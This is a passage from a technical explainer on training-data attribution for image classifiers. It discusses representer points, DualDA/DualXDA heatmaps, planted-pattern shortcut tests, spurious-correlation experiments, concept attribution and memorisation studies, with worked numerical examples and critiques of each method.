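Yeh and colleagues' representer formula gives such a coefficient, α, but it requires a final layer trained in a special way, which most existing networks don't have. They therefore keep everything below the final layer and refit that layer to reproduce the network's predictions, with a penalty on large weights. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, refitting took less than a minute, and the new layer's outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals. Scoring all the training images for a test image then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions.

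Yeh and colleagues call training images with positive terms excitatory and those with negative terms inhibitory. In one example, a network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12. Each showed an antelope with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and was labeled as the other animal. They conclude that the network had learned to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appears with a larger animal. This is plausible, but the same four images might also be inhibitory for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly. Correcting the four labels and retraining the network would be a better test.

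Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, refit the final layer as a support vector machine (SVM). They later expanded the method into a framework called DualXDA, in which the part that scores training images is called DualDA. An SVM is a linear classifier that tries to keep the score of the correct class at least 1 point ahead of every other class. If an image's lead is smaller, the difference is its shortfall, ξ. The refitted layer minimises

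½‖W‖² + C(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_N)

where W holds the weights of all the classes and C sets how much the shortfalls count. The score of a class is again a sum of terms α(f′ · f), one for each training image.

Every training image has one α for each class. If the image's lead is greater than 1, all its α values are zero. If the lead is less than 1, α is C for the image's own class and −C for the strongest competing class. If the lead is exactly 1, α can lie between these limits. An image's α values add up to zero, so it lowers the scores of other classes by the same total amount as it raises the score of its own.

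The same match can therefore count for or against a class. The striped training photograph above has a dot product of 2 with the test image, whatever its label. The table shows what it adds to the zebra score in three cases.

| Training photograph | α for "zebra" | Contribution to the zebra score | Share of each striped pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "zebra" | 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Labelled "tiger", zebra a close second | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
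| Labelled "tiger", classified easily | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With representer points, the easily classified tiger would have a small coefficient instead of zero. The SVM gives a much shorter list of training images, especially when C is large. On Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a collection of animal photographs, 0.1% of the training images accounted for nearly all of the scores at C = 0.1.

### Contribution and removal within the SVM

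Yolcu and colleagues also connect these contributions to the effects of removing training images. They aim to prove that a training image's DualDA score is the rate at which the class score falls as the image counts for less in the SVM, provided that the image's lead is not exactly 1. The result actually requires that no training image's lead is exactly 1, because the proof treats the loss as smooth and the loss has a kink at each such point.

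A two-class SVM with one weight, w, and C = 1 shows the problem. Training image A has a feature value of 1 and training image B has 0.5, so their leads are w and 0.5w. The best value of w is 1, which gives A a lead of exactly 1 and B a lead of 0.5, which falls short of 1. The coefficients are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so w = 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5, and each image contributes half of w.

Removing A reduces w to 0.5. Removing B leaves w unchanged because A's coefficient rises from 0.5 to 1. B meets the proof's condition and contributes half of every score, but its removal effect is zero. DualDA scores therefore measure contributions, and using them to estimate removal effects requires a separate check, even within the SVM.

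### Two heatmaps for one training image

The second part of the framework, XDA, shows which regions of both images account for a DualDA score. It has four steps:

1. Choose a test image, a class and one training image, and take that training image's term, α(f′ · f).
2. Write the term as a sum over the latent features, α f′₁f₁ + α f′₂f₂ + … + α f′_d f_d. Each product is the amount that starts at one latent feature.
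3. Use LRP to pass these amounts down through the network to the pixels of the test image. This gives the test heatmap.
4. Start again from the same amounts and pass them down to the pixels of the training image, using the activations it produces in the network. This gives the training heatmap.

The striped zebra photograph contributes a term of 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the zebra score. The test heatmap assigns all of it to the striped cell at the top left, and the training heatmap assigns 0.5 to each of the two striped cells. Each heatmap therefore sums to 1.

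Preserving the total in this way is called conservation, and it also holds across training images. Suppose the only other zebra photograph with a nonzero coefficient shows mostly grass and has the latent vector (0, 1), also with α = 0.5. The zebra weights are then 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.5). These are the same weights as in the first section, so the test heatmaps add up to the class activation map.

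| Test heatmap | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the striped photograph | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| From the grassy photograph | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

XDA can thus divide an ordinary saliency map of the test image into one map per training image. Yeh and colleagues had already done this with gradient maps. For a test photograph of a zebra, the map from a training image with a clear view of the face focused on the face, while maps from other training images emphasized the background more. Their method did not produce a map of the training image.

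In a real network, the totals are only approximate, because the SVM doesn't reproduce the original scores exactly and some LRP rules lose a little of the score. Conservation also doesn't guarantee that the amounts reach the right pixels, since a map that spread the score evenly over the photograph would have the correct total too. To make its VGG-16 heatmaps more legible, the DualXDA paper divides each amount evenly among a unit's inputs in the first ten layers, so the maps' fine detail is weak evidence of which individual pixels mattered.

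### What two separate maps leave out

XDA needs two backward passes for each pair of images, while BiLRP would need 4,096 with the 2,048 latent features of a ResNet-50. XDA needs fewer passes because it adds up the latent features before the maps reach the pixels. As a result, it doesn't record which region of one image matches which region of the other.

Suppose a different training photograph has stripes at the top left, (4, 0), grass at the top right, (0, 4), and nothing below. Its dot product with the test image is again 2. With α = 0.5, its training heatmap gives 0.5 to each of the top two cells, the same as for the photograph with stripes in both. The cell pairs would show that the top right cell now matches the grass in the test image. The XDA maps don't show this, so the user has to work it out from the photographs, which is easy with stripes and grass but could be hard with a fox's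 face.

An appendix to the DualXDA paper describes a partial remedy, which is to compute a pair of heatmaps, one for each image, for a single latent feature. BiLRP multiplies together such a pair for each feature, so the maps link regions of the two images, but only for the chosen feature. In an example with a turtle, the three features that contributed most responded to turtles, to domes such as shells and helmets, and to scaly or dimpled surfaces such as golf balls and artichokes. Yolcu and colleagues caution that a single feature often represents several things.

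### Wolves, foxes and a handwritten 2

The paper's main example is an AwA2 photograph that a VGG-16 correctly labels as a wolf. The ordinary LRP map shows that the ears, the fur and parts of the background support this label, but the eyes and snout count against it. XDA traces the negative part to training photographs of foxes, which are the strongest opponents of "wolf". Their heatmaps highlight the eyes and snout in both images. Yolcu and colleagues conclude that the network associates this kind of face more with foxes than with wolves.

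The wolf photographs that support the label also produce different maps. Two of them hardly show a snout, and their test heatmaps give the test wolf's snout little or no positive score. Two others show the face clearly, and their test heatmaps give the snout a high positive score. All four have the same label, so the maps depend on what the training photograph shows and not only on its class. Bacha and George's published examples do not show whether the same is true of their own maps.

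Other examples show problems with the labels. The training image that counted most strongly against a dalmatian was a photograph of a collie next to a dalmatian, labelled "collie", and the map gave the dalmatian in it a negative score. For a handwritten 3, the one that counted most strongly against it was another 3, labelled 5. Finding such errors is useful even if removing the image would hardly change the prediction.

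Yolcu and colleagues also erased parts of a handwritten 2 and recalculated the scores of its five most important training images. Three of those images had a similar arc at the top, and two did not.

| Part erased from the test digit | Average fall in score, three images with the arc | Average fall in score, two images without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base | about 60% | about 70% |
| Upper arc | about 67% | about 51% |

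Erasing the arc lowered the scores more for the images that shared it, as the heatmaps had suggested, but all the scores fell substantially and the experiment used only one digit. The experiment also left the training images and their coefficients unchanged, so it tests whether the maps show what the similarity depends on, not whether the network learned the arc from those three images.

### Rankings and speed

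The DualXDA paper compares DualDA with eight other ways of scoring training images, using a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on AwA2. One of its seven kinds of test uses a planted shortcut, which the next section discusses. The others check whether the top images share the test image's class or subclass, whether the scores reveal wrong labels, and whether they predict the results of retraining.

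| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualDA's average rank among nine methods | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| Speed relative to the fastest version of influence functions | 175 times | 383 times | 520 times |

After a short preparation, DualDA took between 0.2 and 4 milliseconds to score all the training images for a test image, not counting the extra computation for the XDA heatmaps. The slowest version of influence functions needed 35 minutes per test image on AwA2, even though it used only the final layer.

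The rankings are less convincing. DualDA's perfect result on AwA2 in the test of whether the top images share the predicted class follows from its formula. The latent features are never negative, so a score can be positive only if α is positive, and α is positive only for training images with that class label. The subclass test is more informative because it merges unrelated classes before training and checks whether the top images come from the same original class. DualDA came second on AwA2, and no method scored above 0.8.

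The published comparisons also use the best value of C for each test, which a user wouldn't know in advance. One test retrains the network on only the 10% of training images with the lowest scores. If the scores are good, accuracy should be low, because the useful images are missing.

| Value of C | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on AwA2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000000001 | 53% | 53% |
| 10 | 98% | 12% |

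The smallest value works best on MNIST, and the largest works best on AwA2. A similar test retrains the network on the 10% of images with the highest scores, and accuracy should be high. DualDA reached 87% on AwA2, compared with 82% for the next best method. On CIFAR-10 it reached 57%, while a version of influence functions reached 69%.

Both retraining tests rank the training images by their average importance over many test images, so they provide little evidence about a single prediction. The linear datamodeling score, described in the previous section, evaluates individual predictions, and DualDA ranked third on it for AwA2.

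### How closely the SVM follows the network

DualDA explains the SVM, so its scores apply to the original network only if the SVM and the network behave alike. Yolcu and colleagues compared the two models' final-layer weights, class scores and predictions on all three datasets. They report high similarity overall, about the same as for representer points. On most measures, similarity was highest at C = 0.001. Very large values of C noticeably reduced the SVM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and AwA2.

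Close agreement doesn't determine how to divide the score between the training images. In the ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a class has 512 weights and the training set has 50,000 images, so many different sets of coefficients produce exactly the same weights and predictions. If two photographs are identical, for instance, one could get the whole coefficient or each could get half. The loss function used for refitting determines which set is chosen, which is why representer points spread a score over many images and DualDA concentrates it on a few.

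The short list therefore partly reflects the choice of an SVM and doesn't show that the original network relied on only a few images. Yolcu and colleagues also shortened the list for representer points by keeping only the largest coefficients. The refitted layer quickly stopped resembling the original network on MNIST and AwA2, so the small coefficients had mattered collectively.

### What the fixed layers leave unexplained

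The main limitation of both representer points and DualDA is that they refit the final layer and treat all the layers below it as fixed. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes this about representer points, which depend only on the representation that enters the final layer, whereas influence functions can use the whole model.

In the worked example, the striped photograph contributes 1 because the training and test cells both contain a 4 for stripes. The decomposition explains how the photograph affects the weight that the zebra class gives to stripes, but not why the network has a filter that outputs a 4 for stripes. That filter may have developed from many photographs early in training. If the network now classifies those photographs easily, their coefficients are zero and they don't appear in the explanation.

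As with the earlier methods, pretraining makes the gap larger, and Yeh and colleagues demonstrated their formula on a pretrained ResNet-50. One could also fit the SVM to the latent vectors of labelled photographs the network had never seen, and XDA would produce the same kind of heatmaps for them. Those photographs would have contributed only to the new final layer.

Yeh and colleagues point out that their theorem can also apply to a hidden ReLU layer, by treating that layer as the output of a smaller network. This could divide a stripe filter's response between training images. But the division would still treat the layers below as fixed, so it would explain the stripe filter in terms of edge and texture filters whose origin remained unknown. Repeating the division for every layer would require refitting each one, and small differences from the original network could accumulate.

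## Tests in which the source of a feature is known

For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which training images taught the network to detect stripes, so there is no correct answer to compare a method's output with. Researchers can create one by planting a feature of their own. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a class and some of its training images.
2. Add the same artificial pattern, such as a coloured square, to each of these images.
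3. Train a network on the altered training set.
4. Add the pattern to test images of other classes, and check whether the network now tends to predict the chosen class.
5. Apply the attribution method to these predictions. It should return the marked training images and highlight the pattern in them.

Only the marked images can have taught the network to link the pattern with the class. Training a second network on the unmarked originals also directly shows the effect of removing the pattern, because the two training sets differ only in that region. Step 4 is necessary because the network may not learn the pattern, and a method that returned the marked images would then be responding to something else.

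### How few images are enough

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) carried out the first four steps with very few marked images. They marked 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 100 or more images of one class in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have 50,000 or 60,000 training images each. Of the seven patterns they used, three were small, three were random noise of increasing strength over the whole image, and one resembled the digit 1 and was added to images of zeros.

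They measured the result with a spurious score. Write p(x) for the probability that the network gives to the marked class for a test image x. The score is the share of test images for which

p(x with the pattern) − p(x) > 1 / number of classes

All three datasets have ten classes, so the threshold is 0.1. If the pattern raises the probability of "airplane" from 2% to 15%, for example, the image counts towards the score, even though the network may still label it correctly.

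With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose clearly between zero and three marked images in both classes tried in each of the three datasets. In some cases, a single marked image out of 60,000 was enough. The comparison with zero marked images matters because a strong pattern can also disturb a network trained without it.

It took more marked images to cause wrong predictions than to shift probabilities. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked images. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% for all the CIFAR-10 networks, so a standard test would not have revealed the shortcut.

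### Strong and weak patterns

The spurious score depended heavily on the choice of pattern. Yang and colleagues measured a pattern's strength as the straight-line distance between an image's pixel values with and without it. Across the seven patterns, strength correlated with the average spurious score at between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the dataset. They also suggest that networks learn scattered patterns more easily than compact ones, but their patterns don't separate the effect of scatter from that of strength. In CIFAR-10, even the weakest noise pattern had a strength of 7.7, compared with 4.3 for the strongest small pattern.

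A version of the ridge regression from the first section shows why strength matters so much. Suppose k training examples carry a pattern of strength c, all of them have the label 1, and the model has no other information about them. With a penalty λ on large weights, the pattern then adds

kc² / (kc² + λ)

to the prediction for a test example that carries it. The table uses λ = 10.

| Marked examples | Added to the prediction, strength 1 | Added to the prediction, strength 4 |
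|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Making the pattern four times as strong has the same effect as using sixteen times as many examples. The model exaggerates the effect of the first few examples, because in a real image the ordinary features already explain much of the label. But Yang and colleagues find a similar steep rise from zero in a linear regression that includes ordinary features and random noise, provided the pattern is strong compared with the noise. Noise in the pattern's direction works like a larger λ. In their neural networks, adding noise to the training images or increasing the penalty on large weights lowered the spurious score, but neither fully prevented the networks from learning the pattern.

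The type of network also matters. The main MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results come from fully connected networks, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel, while the CIFAR-10 results come from a ResNet. When Yang and colleagues compared architectures on the strongest small pattern, fully connected networks learned it from fewer than 100 images, a convolutional network needed somewhat more, and ResNets and a VGG16 hardly learned it.

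The tests of the ResNets and the VGG16 used only CIFAR-10, and training shifted each image by up to four pixels and mirrored half of the images at random. This moved the pattern and may sometimes have cut off part of it, so the architecture may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a ResNet that learns strong noise from three images may overlook a small pattern.

### Natural backgrounds

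Yang and colleagues also tried the experiment without artificial patterns. They used NICO++, a collection of photographs each labeled with an object and a context, such as grass, water or autumn. They removed all images with one context from the training set, then put back a few from a single class. If grass appears only behind bicycles, for instance, the network might label other objects on grass as bicycles.

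In five of nine such trials, ten images were enough to significantly increase the number of these mistakes. With bicycles on grass, it took 20. In all the trials with grass or dim light, 100 images had a significant effect.

The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the ten photographs probably taught it only to associate grass with a class, not to recognise grass.

A single photograph can create such an association by accident. Yang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Leino and Fredrikson, in which the training set contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The resulting classifier gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any image with a pink background.

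### Removing the marked images after training

Yang and colleagues tested whether deleting the marked images would repair networks that had already learned the pattern. They used the strongest noise pattern, placed in 3 to 100 training images, and continued training the finished networks without those images for 70 passes over the data, as long as the original training. The spurious scores stayed about the same. Adjusting the parameters with an influence function for the whole group of marked images didn't help either.

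The regression may explain why further training had so little effect. An example without the pattern has a value of zero for that feature, so its loss has no gradient for the corresponding weight. Only the penalty on large weights would reduce that weight. In a deep network the gradient may not be exactly zero, but images without the pattern still do little to undo the association.

Networks trained without any marked images scored clearly lower, so the removal effect was not small. The influence function's failure is consistent with the earlier regression example, where its estimate was least accurate for the only source of a feature.

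The scores did not change after further training. This adds to the earlier doubt about Kenny and colleagues' covering experiment, because fine-tuning may not erase what a network has already learned.

### A red square on the sheep

Bacha and George carried out the final step of the procedure, using grad-cos to derive maps of training images. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The network came to rely on the square and often labelled unmarked sheep in the test set as cows.

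For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. It could not have shown the cause, which was that the test image lacked the square. The training images that grad-cos ranked as most influential showed sheep with the square, and the map of the top-ranked image highlighted the square.

The map is better evidence than the ranking, because the training images of sheep carried the square, so any method that returned a sheep would also have returned a marked image. The comparison with Grad-CAM is a little unfair. Grad-CAM would probably have highlighted the square if Bacha and George had applied it to a marked training image. The example shows that a user sometimes needs to look at the training data, but an ordinary saliency map might then be enough to find the shortcut.

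The other methods would handle the unmarked sheep badly. A patch search starts from a region of the test image, and no region of this image resembles the square. Dividing the dot product between regions would give the square no share, because a feature that responds only to the square is zero in the test image. Bacha and George's map can still highlight the square because it measures sensitivity, and changing the square would change the training image's gradient.

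Painting over the square could lower or raise grad-cos, because the square might make the two images' gradients more alike or might be the main reason they differ. If it is the main reason they differ, grad-cos would rise, because the network would then respond to the training image much more as it does to the unmarked sheep. Repeating the calculation with the square painted over would show which is true.

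### Marking a growing share of the dogs

The sheep experiment rests on a few pictures, so Bacha and George also ran a quantitative experiment. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch on the dog, ship and automobile classes of CIFAR-10. Before training, they added a coloured square to the lower right corner of a share of the dog images, and they repeated the experiment with 17 different shares between 0% and 100%. They then tested each network on ships with the square, a combination that never occurred in training.

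As the share of marked dogs increased, the networks soon began to label marked ships as dogs. They continued to recognise unmarked dogs until nearly all the dogs in the training set had the square. This makes sense, because the unmarked dogs still train the network to recognise dogs without the square, while no training image shows a ship with one.

To test the maps, Bacha and George took five marked ships for each share of dogs carrying the square and found the ten training images whose gradients most strongly opposed each ship. They computed a map for each training image, kept the top 10% of pixels, and measured what fraction of them fell inside the square. This fraction rose as more dogs carried the square, and so did the network's reliance on it.

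This experiment is more relevant to the source of a feature than the earlier test of the maps, which used images the network had never trained on. Here the network had trained on the marked dogs, and the maps increasingly highlighted the part of them it had learned from.

Some of the rise would occur even if the method chose dogs at random, because the share of chosen dogs with the square would rise from about 5% to about 95% as the share among all the dogs did. The measurement therefore depends on both how well the method finds marked images and how well it finds the square within them. Reporting the fraction for marked images alone would separate the two.

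A coloured square also has sharp edges, which some saliency methods highlight regardless of what the network has learned. Bacha and George could check for this by putting the same square on equal shares of the dog, ship and automobile images. The square would then not help the network tell the classes apart, so a good map should highlight little of it.

The amounts of planted data are also much larger than in the work of Yang and colleagues. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of dogs, so each percentage point is 50 images. The results may not apply to a pattern that appears only three times.

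### Ranking every training image

In *DualXDA*, Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024) use planted patterns to compare nine ways of scoring training images, including DualDA, grad-cos and representer points. They add a small box in the centre, or a frame around the edge, to randomly chosen training images of one class. After training, they add the same pattern to images of other classes and keep only those that the network now assigns to the marked class. The pattern is probably the main reason for these predictions, so the marked training images should get the highest scores.

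The shortcut-detection score measures how well a method separates the training images marked with the pattern from the rest. At each position in the ranking for a test image, precision is the share of images so far that are marked, and recall is the share of all marked images found so far. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is commonly calculated by averaging the precision at the position of each marked image, as in this example with two marked images among ten.

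| Positions of the marked images | Precision at each | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1st and 4th | 1, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5th and 10th | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |

A perfect score requires every marked image to rank above every unmarked one. Randomly ranking a large training set gives a score about equal to the share of marked images in it, so the same score can be good or bad depending on how rare the pattern is.

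On AwA2, the collection of animal photographs, DualDA scored 1, representer points scored 0.2, and the other seven methods failed almost completely. One of those seven, grad-cos, had found marked images for Bacha and George.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Bacha and George looked only at the top few training images for each test image, whereas this score counts the position of every marked image. Yolcu and colleagues also saved memory by randomly projecting each ResNet-50 gradient down to 128 numbers. This adds an error of roughly 0.09 to a cosine near zero, enough to change the order of many images. Grad-cos, grad-dot and TracIn might do better with full gradients.

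DualDA's result depends heavily on C, the setting that controls how many training images get a nonzero coefficient. On MNIST, it failed when C was 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1, but scored 1 when C was 0.000000001. Yolcu and colleagues think a small C helps because it keeps more of the marked images in the list.

There may be another reason. Lowering C shrinks the weights of the refitted layer until no training image leads by the required 1 point. Every image of the marked class then has the same coefficient, C, so its rank within the class depends only on its dot product with the test image. If this happened on MNIST, the perfect score came from a search for similar latent vectors among images with the right label. Such a search can find a vivid pattern well, but its success would not show that the coefficients identify the images from which the network learned the pattern.

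The score also applies only to whole images. It doesn't test whether the XDA heatmaps find the box or the frame within them.

### Image generators

Researchers have used the same idea for models that generate images from text, whose training sets can contain billions of images. Retraining one of these models for each image is infeasible. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues instead briefly fine-tune a trained generator on an exemplar, which is either one photograph of an object or a small set of pictures in the same style. They then have it generate new images of that object or in that style, such as a watercolour of a photographed cat. A good attribution method should rank the exemplar above random images from the original training set.

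Each round of fine-tuning takes about six minutes, so they could make more than 18,000 such models and over four million images. They call the result a "noisy but informative ground truth". The exemplar certainly influenced the watercolour, but so did the pictures of cats and the watercolours in the original training set, and the test counts all of those as wrong answers.

The design also favours methods that look for visual similarity. Wang and colleagues removed the object categories where the generator did not reproduce the exemplar faithfully, so the remaining outputs tend to resemble their sources. They note that visual similarity is not the same as influence. Fine-tuning on one photograph also gives it far more weight than it would have among billions of others. They partly address this by testing on models tuned with 100 to 1,000 unrelated images, and report that a similarity measure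 they had trained on the small sets still worked.

Nguyen, Le Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extend data attribution to image regions in *Region-Level Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They built a large synthetic dataset in which the influential region of each training image is known, and used it to train a detector that marks such regions. They report that the detector traces generated content back to the training data more accurately than existing methods. It learns from the links they built into the dataset, so its accuracy on ordinary generated images depends on how closely the real links between those images and their training data resemble the built-in ones.

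### From a planted patch to stripes

A planted square is much easier to trace than a zebra's stripes. It has the same pixels in every marked image, so the network is likely to represent it in nearly the same way each time, and a simple search for similar vectors may find all the copies. Stripes vary in width, angle and lighting, and they usually appear with other signs of a zebra, such as its legs and mane. Sofas and tents can have stripes too, whereas nothing like the square appears in the unmarked training images. The shortcut-detection score also requires a list of the correct images, which nobody could draw up for stripes.

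Some planted features, such as the compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' bird photographs, affect the whole image and have no region to find.

A failure in these tests is therefore more informative than a success. If a method can't find the source of a bright square in a fixed corner, even with full gradients and reasonable settings, it is unlikely to find the source of a stripe filter. A method that succeeds may be useful for similar artefacts, such as the watermark in Gautam and colleagues' horse photographs.

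The NICO++ photographs would allow a harder test, because grass looks different in every picture and surrounds the object instead of covering a fixed spot. The experimenter still knows which ten images introduced the association between grass and bicycles. Yang and colleagues measured only the network's mistakes. Researchers could apply an attribution method to those mistakes and check whether it returns the ten photographs and highlights the grass in them rather than the bicycles.

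## Why a feature seldom comes from a single training image

Stripes appear in hundreds of ordinary photographs, and a network could have learned much the same thing from many of them, though it can learn a strong planted pattern from as few as three images.

In Bacha and George's ridge regression, with the same values as before, a single informative example accounts for the whole prediction of 2.4 at the test point (0, 3). With n identical copies of that example, the formulas are

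prediction = 12n / (4n + 1)

contribution of each copy = 12 / (4n + 1)

removal effect of one copy = 12 / ((4n + 1)(4n − 3))

With ten copies, the model predicts 2.93 and each copy contributes 0.293. Removing one copy lowers the prediction by only 0.008, because the model still predicts 2.92 from the other nine. With n copies, each copy's contribution is 4n − 3 times the effect of removing it. This ratio is 1 for a single copy, 37 for ten copies and 397 for a hundred.

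### Removing thousands of images for one concept

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of redundancy in real photographs. They asked which training images a ResNet-18 needed to learn a concept, and they detected the concept with a probe, a small linear classifier trained on the output of a hidden layer without changing the network. If the probe can tell whether new images show the concept, the layer contains information about it.

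One of their two concepts was snakes, which cover 17 ImageNet classes. The other was a "high-low frequency" transition, where a finely detailed area borders a smooth one, as fur does against a plain background. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train 20 networks from different random seeds on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 images, and fit a probe to each.
2. Use TRAK to score every training image by its importance to the probes' predictions, averaged over a validation set.
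3. Remove the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images with the highest scores.
4. Retrain the networks on the remaining images, fit new probes and compare their accuracy with that of the originals.

The probes detected both concepts as accurately as before, even without the top 10,000 images (about 8% of the training set). The result was the same for sparse probes, which can use only a few of the layer's numbers and might have been easier to disrupt.

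The highest-scoring images also varied a lot. For the snake probe, the top images in an early layer had snake-like textures, while those in later layers showed whole snakes. For the high-low frequency probe, the top images included pomegranate seeds on a flat background and the stitching on a baseball. Scores were mostly similar across images, so the top 10,000 hardly stood out from the rest. Konz and colleagues conclude that the network learns a concept from many examples rather than from a few special ones.

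That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment has several weaknesses. It covers only two concepts. The snake probe's validation set had 170 images, but the high-low frequency probe's had only 20, so each of those 20 counts for five percentage points and a moderate loss could go unnoticed. The result also depends on TRAK identifying the right images, because removing the wrong 10,000 would have little effect even if the network relied on a small group. Removing 10,000 random images would have been a useful comparison.

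The probes are another difficulty, because Konz and colleagues removed images from the networks' training set but not from the probes'. The new snake probe could therefore still learn from snake photographs that the retrained network had never seen. If the layer contained features for scales and curves learned from lizards and ropes, the probe could combine them into a snake detector. Removing every snake photograph from the network's training set and retraining would show how much of the concept comes from other images. The set had only about 2,200 of them, so the experiment would be no larger than the one Konz and colleagues ran.

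### Removing one gorilla at a time

Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026, *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*) ran a related test on a vision transformer that recognises individual gorillas in camera-trap photographs. The network was trained only to tell individuals apart, but a probe on its hidden layers could also tell males from females. On gorillas that neither the network nor the probe had trained on, the probe's AUROC was 0.91, where guessing would give 0.5. This means it gave a random photograph of a male a higher "male" score than a random photograph of a female 91% of the time.

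They then removed all the photographs of one gorilla, refitted the probe, and repeated this for each gorilla in the probe's training set. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.016. A probe trained on just one photograph of each of 46 gorillas also separated the sexes well in the middle and later layers.

Nolting and colleagues used the representer formula to divide the probe's score among the training photographs, and found the contributions much less even. Blackbacks (maturing males) appeared among the largest contributors four times as often as their share of the photographs would suggest. They can be hard to distinguish from adult females, so they lie close to the boundary between the sexes and strongly affect its position. But no single blackback was necessary to the probe, and removing some of the gorillas with large contributions even improved it slightly.

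Changing the penalty on large weights also changed which photographs made up the probe, although it altered the AUROC by only 0.008 on average in the later half of the network. As with DualDA, different selections of photographs can produce almost the same classifier.

The researchers used DualXDA to draw heatmaps for some of the photographs. Most maps highlighted the face and anatomical regions associated with sex, but maps of nursing females often highlighted the infant too. A nursing infant is good evidence that the adult is female, but a probe that relies on this cue may do worse on females without infants.

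Removing one gorilla's photographs at a time cannot test this shortcut, because the photographs of other mothers remain. Testing it would require changing the whole group, for example by covering the infant in every nursing photograph and refitting the probe.

The maps of the test photographs were also very similar across training photographs. The network gives the gorilla photographs latent vectors that point in nearly the same direction, so DualXDA starts each map from nearly the same amounts. Nolting and colleagues point out that the similar maps therefore aren't independent evidence from several training photographs.

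The main limitation is that only the probe was refitted. The underlying network had still trained on photographs of the removed gorilla, so the figure of 0.016 leaves out anything the network learned from them.

### Test images that depend on one training image

Some predictions do depend heavily on one training image. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimates how much each training image changes the chance that a network classifies a given test image correctly. If 80% of networks trained with a photograph get the test image right, and 60% of those trained without it do, the photograph's influence is 0.2.

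"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" estimates the effect of removing each training image by comparing networks trained on random 70% subsets of the data. It used 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each image is missing from the training data of about 30% of the networks for its dataset, so the same networks provide estimates for all the images. Removing the images one at a time would have required millions of training runs.

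They also measured each training image's influence on itself, which they call memorisation. This value is high when a network can label the image correctly only if it was trained on that image. They then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images in these pairs | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such training image |
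|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on one training image. Feldman and Zhang attribute this to the many rare kinds of image within a class. If the training set has only one photograph of a certain kind, equivalent to a single copy in the ridge regression, a network has to memorise it to recognise a similar photograph later.

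To check the estimates, they trained new networks without any of the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs. Accuracy on the test images in those pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, and these test images accounted for almost all of the loss. The removed images had therefore been of little use except for classifying a few test images that resembled them.

When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. A model can recognise a second shot of the same scene without learning a general feature such as stripes. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of these showed visually similar images from different sets.

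The table also shows that such cases are rare, since no training image met the criteria for about 97% of the ImageNet test images. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and two separate runs on CIFAR-100 had only about 82% of their selected pairs in common. The random subsets may also make some images look more important than they are, because a subset that leaves out an image sometimes leaves out its near-duplicates too.

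Feldman and Zhang then tried a shortcut that is relevant to the gorilla result. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept everything below the final layer fixed, and refitted only the final layer on the random subsets. The number of training images with a memorisation value above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The fixed layers had already learned from the images missing from the subsets, so the new final layer could still classify them. This method found 457 pairs with an influence above 0.15, but the images in most of these pairs did not look alike.

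An experiment that refits only the last step can therefore miss most of what the network learned from an image. This limitation applies to the experiment that removed single gorillas. It also supports the earlier doubt about representer points and DualDA, which treat the lower layers as fixed too.

### How many images must go before a prediction changes

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) measured where individual predictions fall between one image and 10,000. They trained 300,000 small ResNets, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they recorded the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means the network misclassifies the image.

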